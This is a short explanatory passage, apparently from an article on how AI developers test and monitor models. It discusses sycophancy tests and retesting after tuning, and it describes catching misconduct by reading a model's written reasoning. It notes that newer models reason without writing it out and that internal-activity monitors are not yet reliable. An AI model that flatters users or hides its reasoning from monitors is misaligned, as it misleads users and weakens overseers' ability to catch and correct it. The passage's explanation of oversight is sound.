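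The developer also has to check that the repair has not caused a new problem. A sycophancy test therefore needs some conversations in which the user is right; otherwise, a model that contradicts everyone will get full marks. GPT-5's users had a milder complaint, that the model was too formal. Making the model warmer in response could have brought back some of the flattery, so OpenAI needed to run its sycophancy tests again.

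Even a model that passes both checks needs monitoring while in use, because people will put it in situations no tester thought of and the developer will keep updating it. OpenAI discovered its mistake this way, after its other checks had failed. Developers often catch misconduct by reading the reasoning a model writes down before it acts, but this is becoming harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now also runs monitors that examine a model's internal activity directly, though its researchers do not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.
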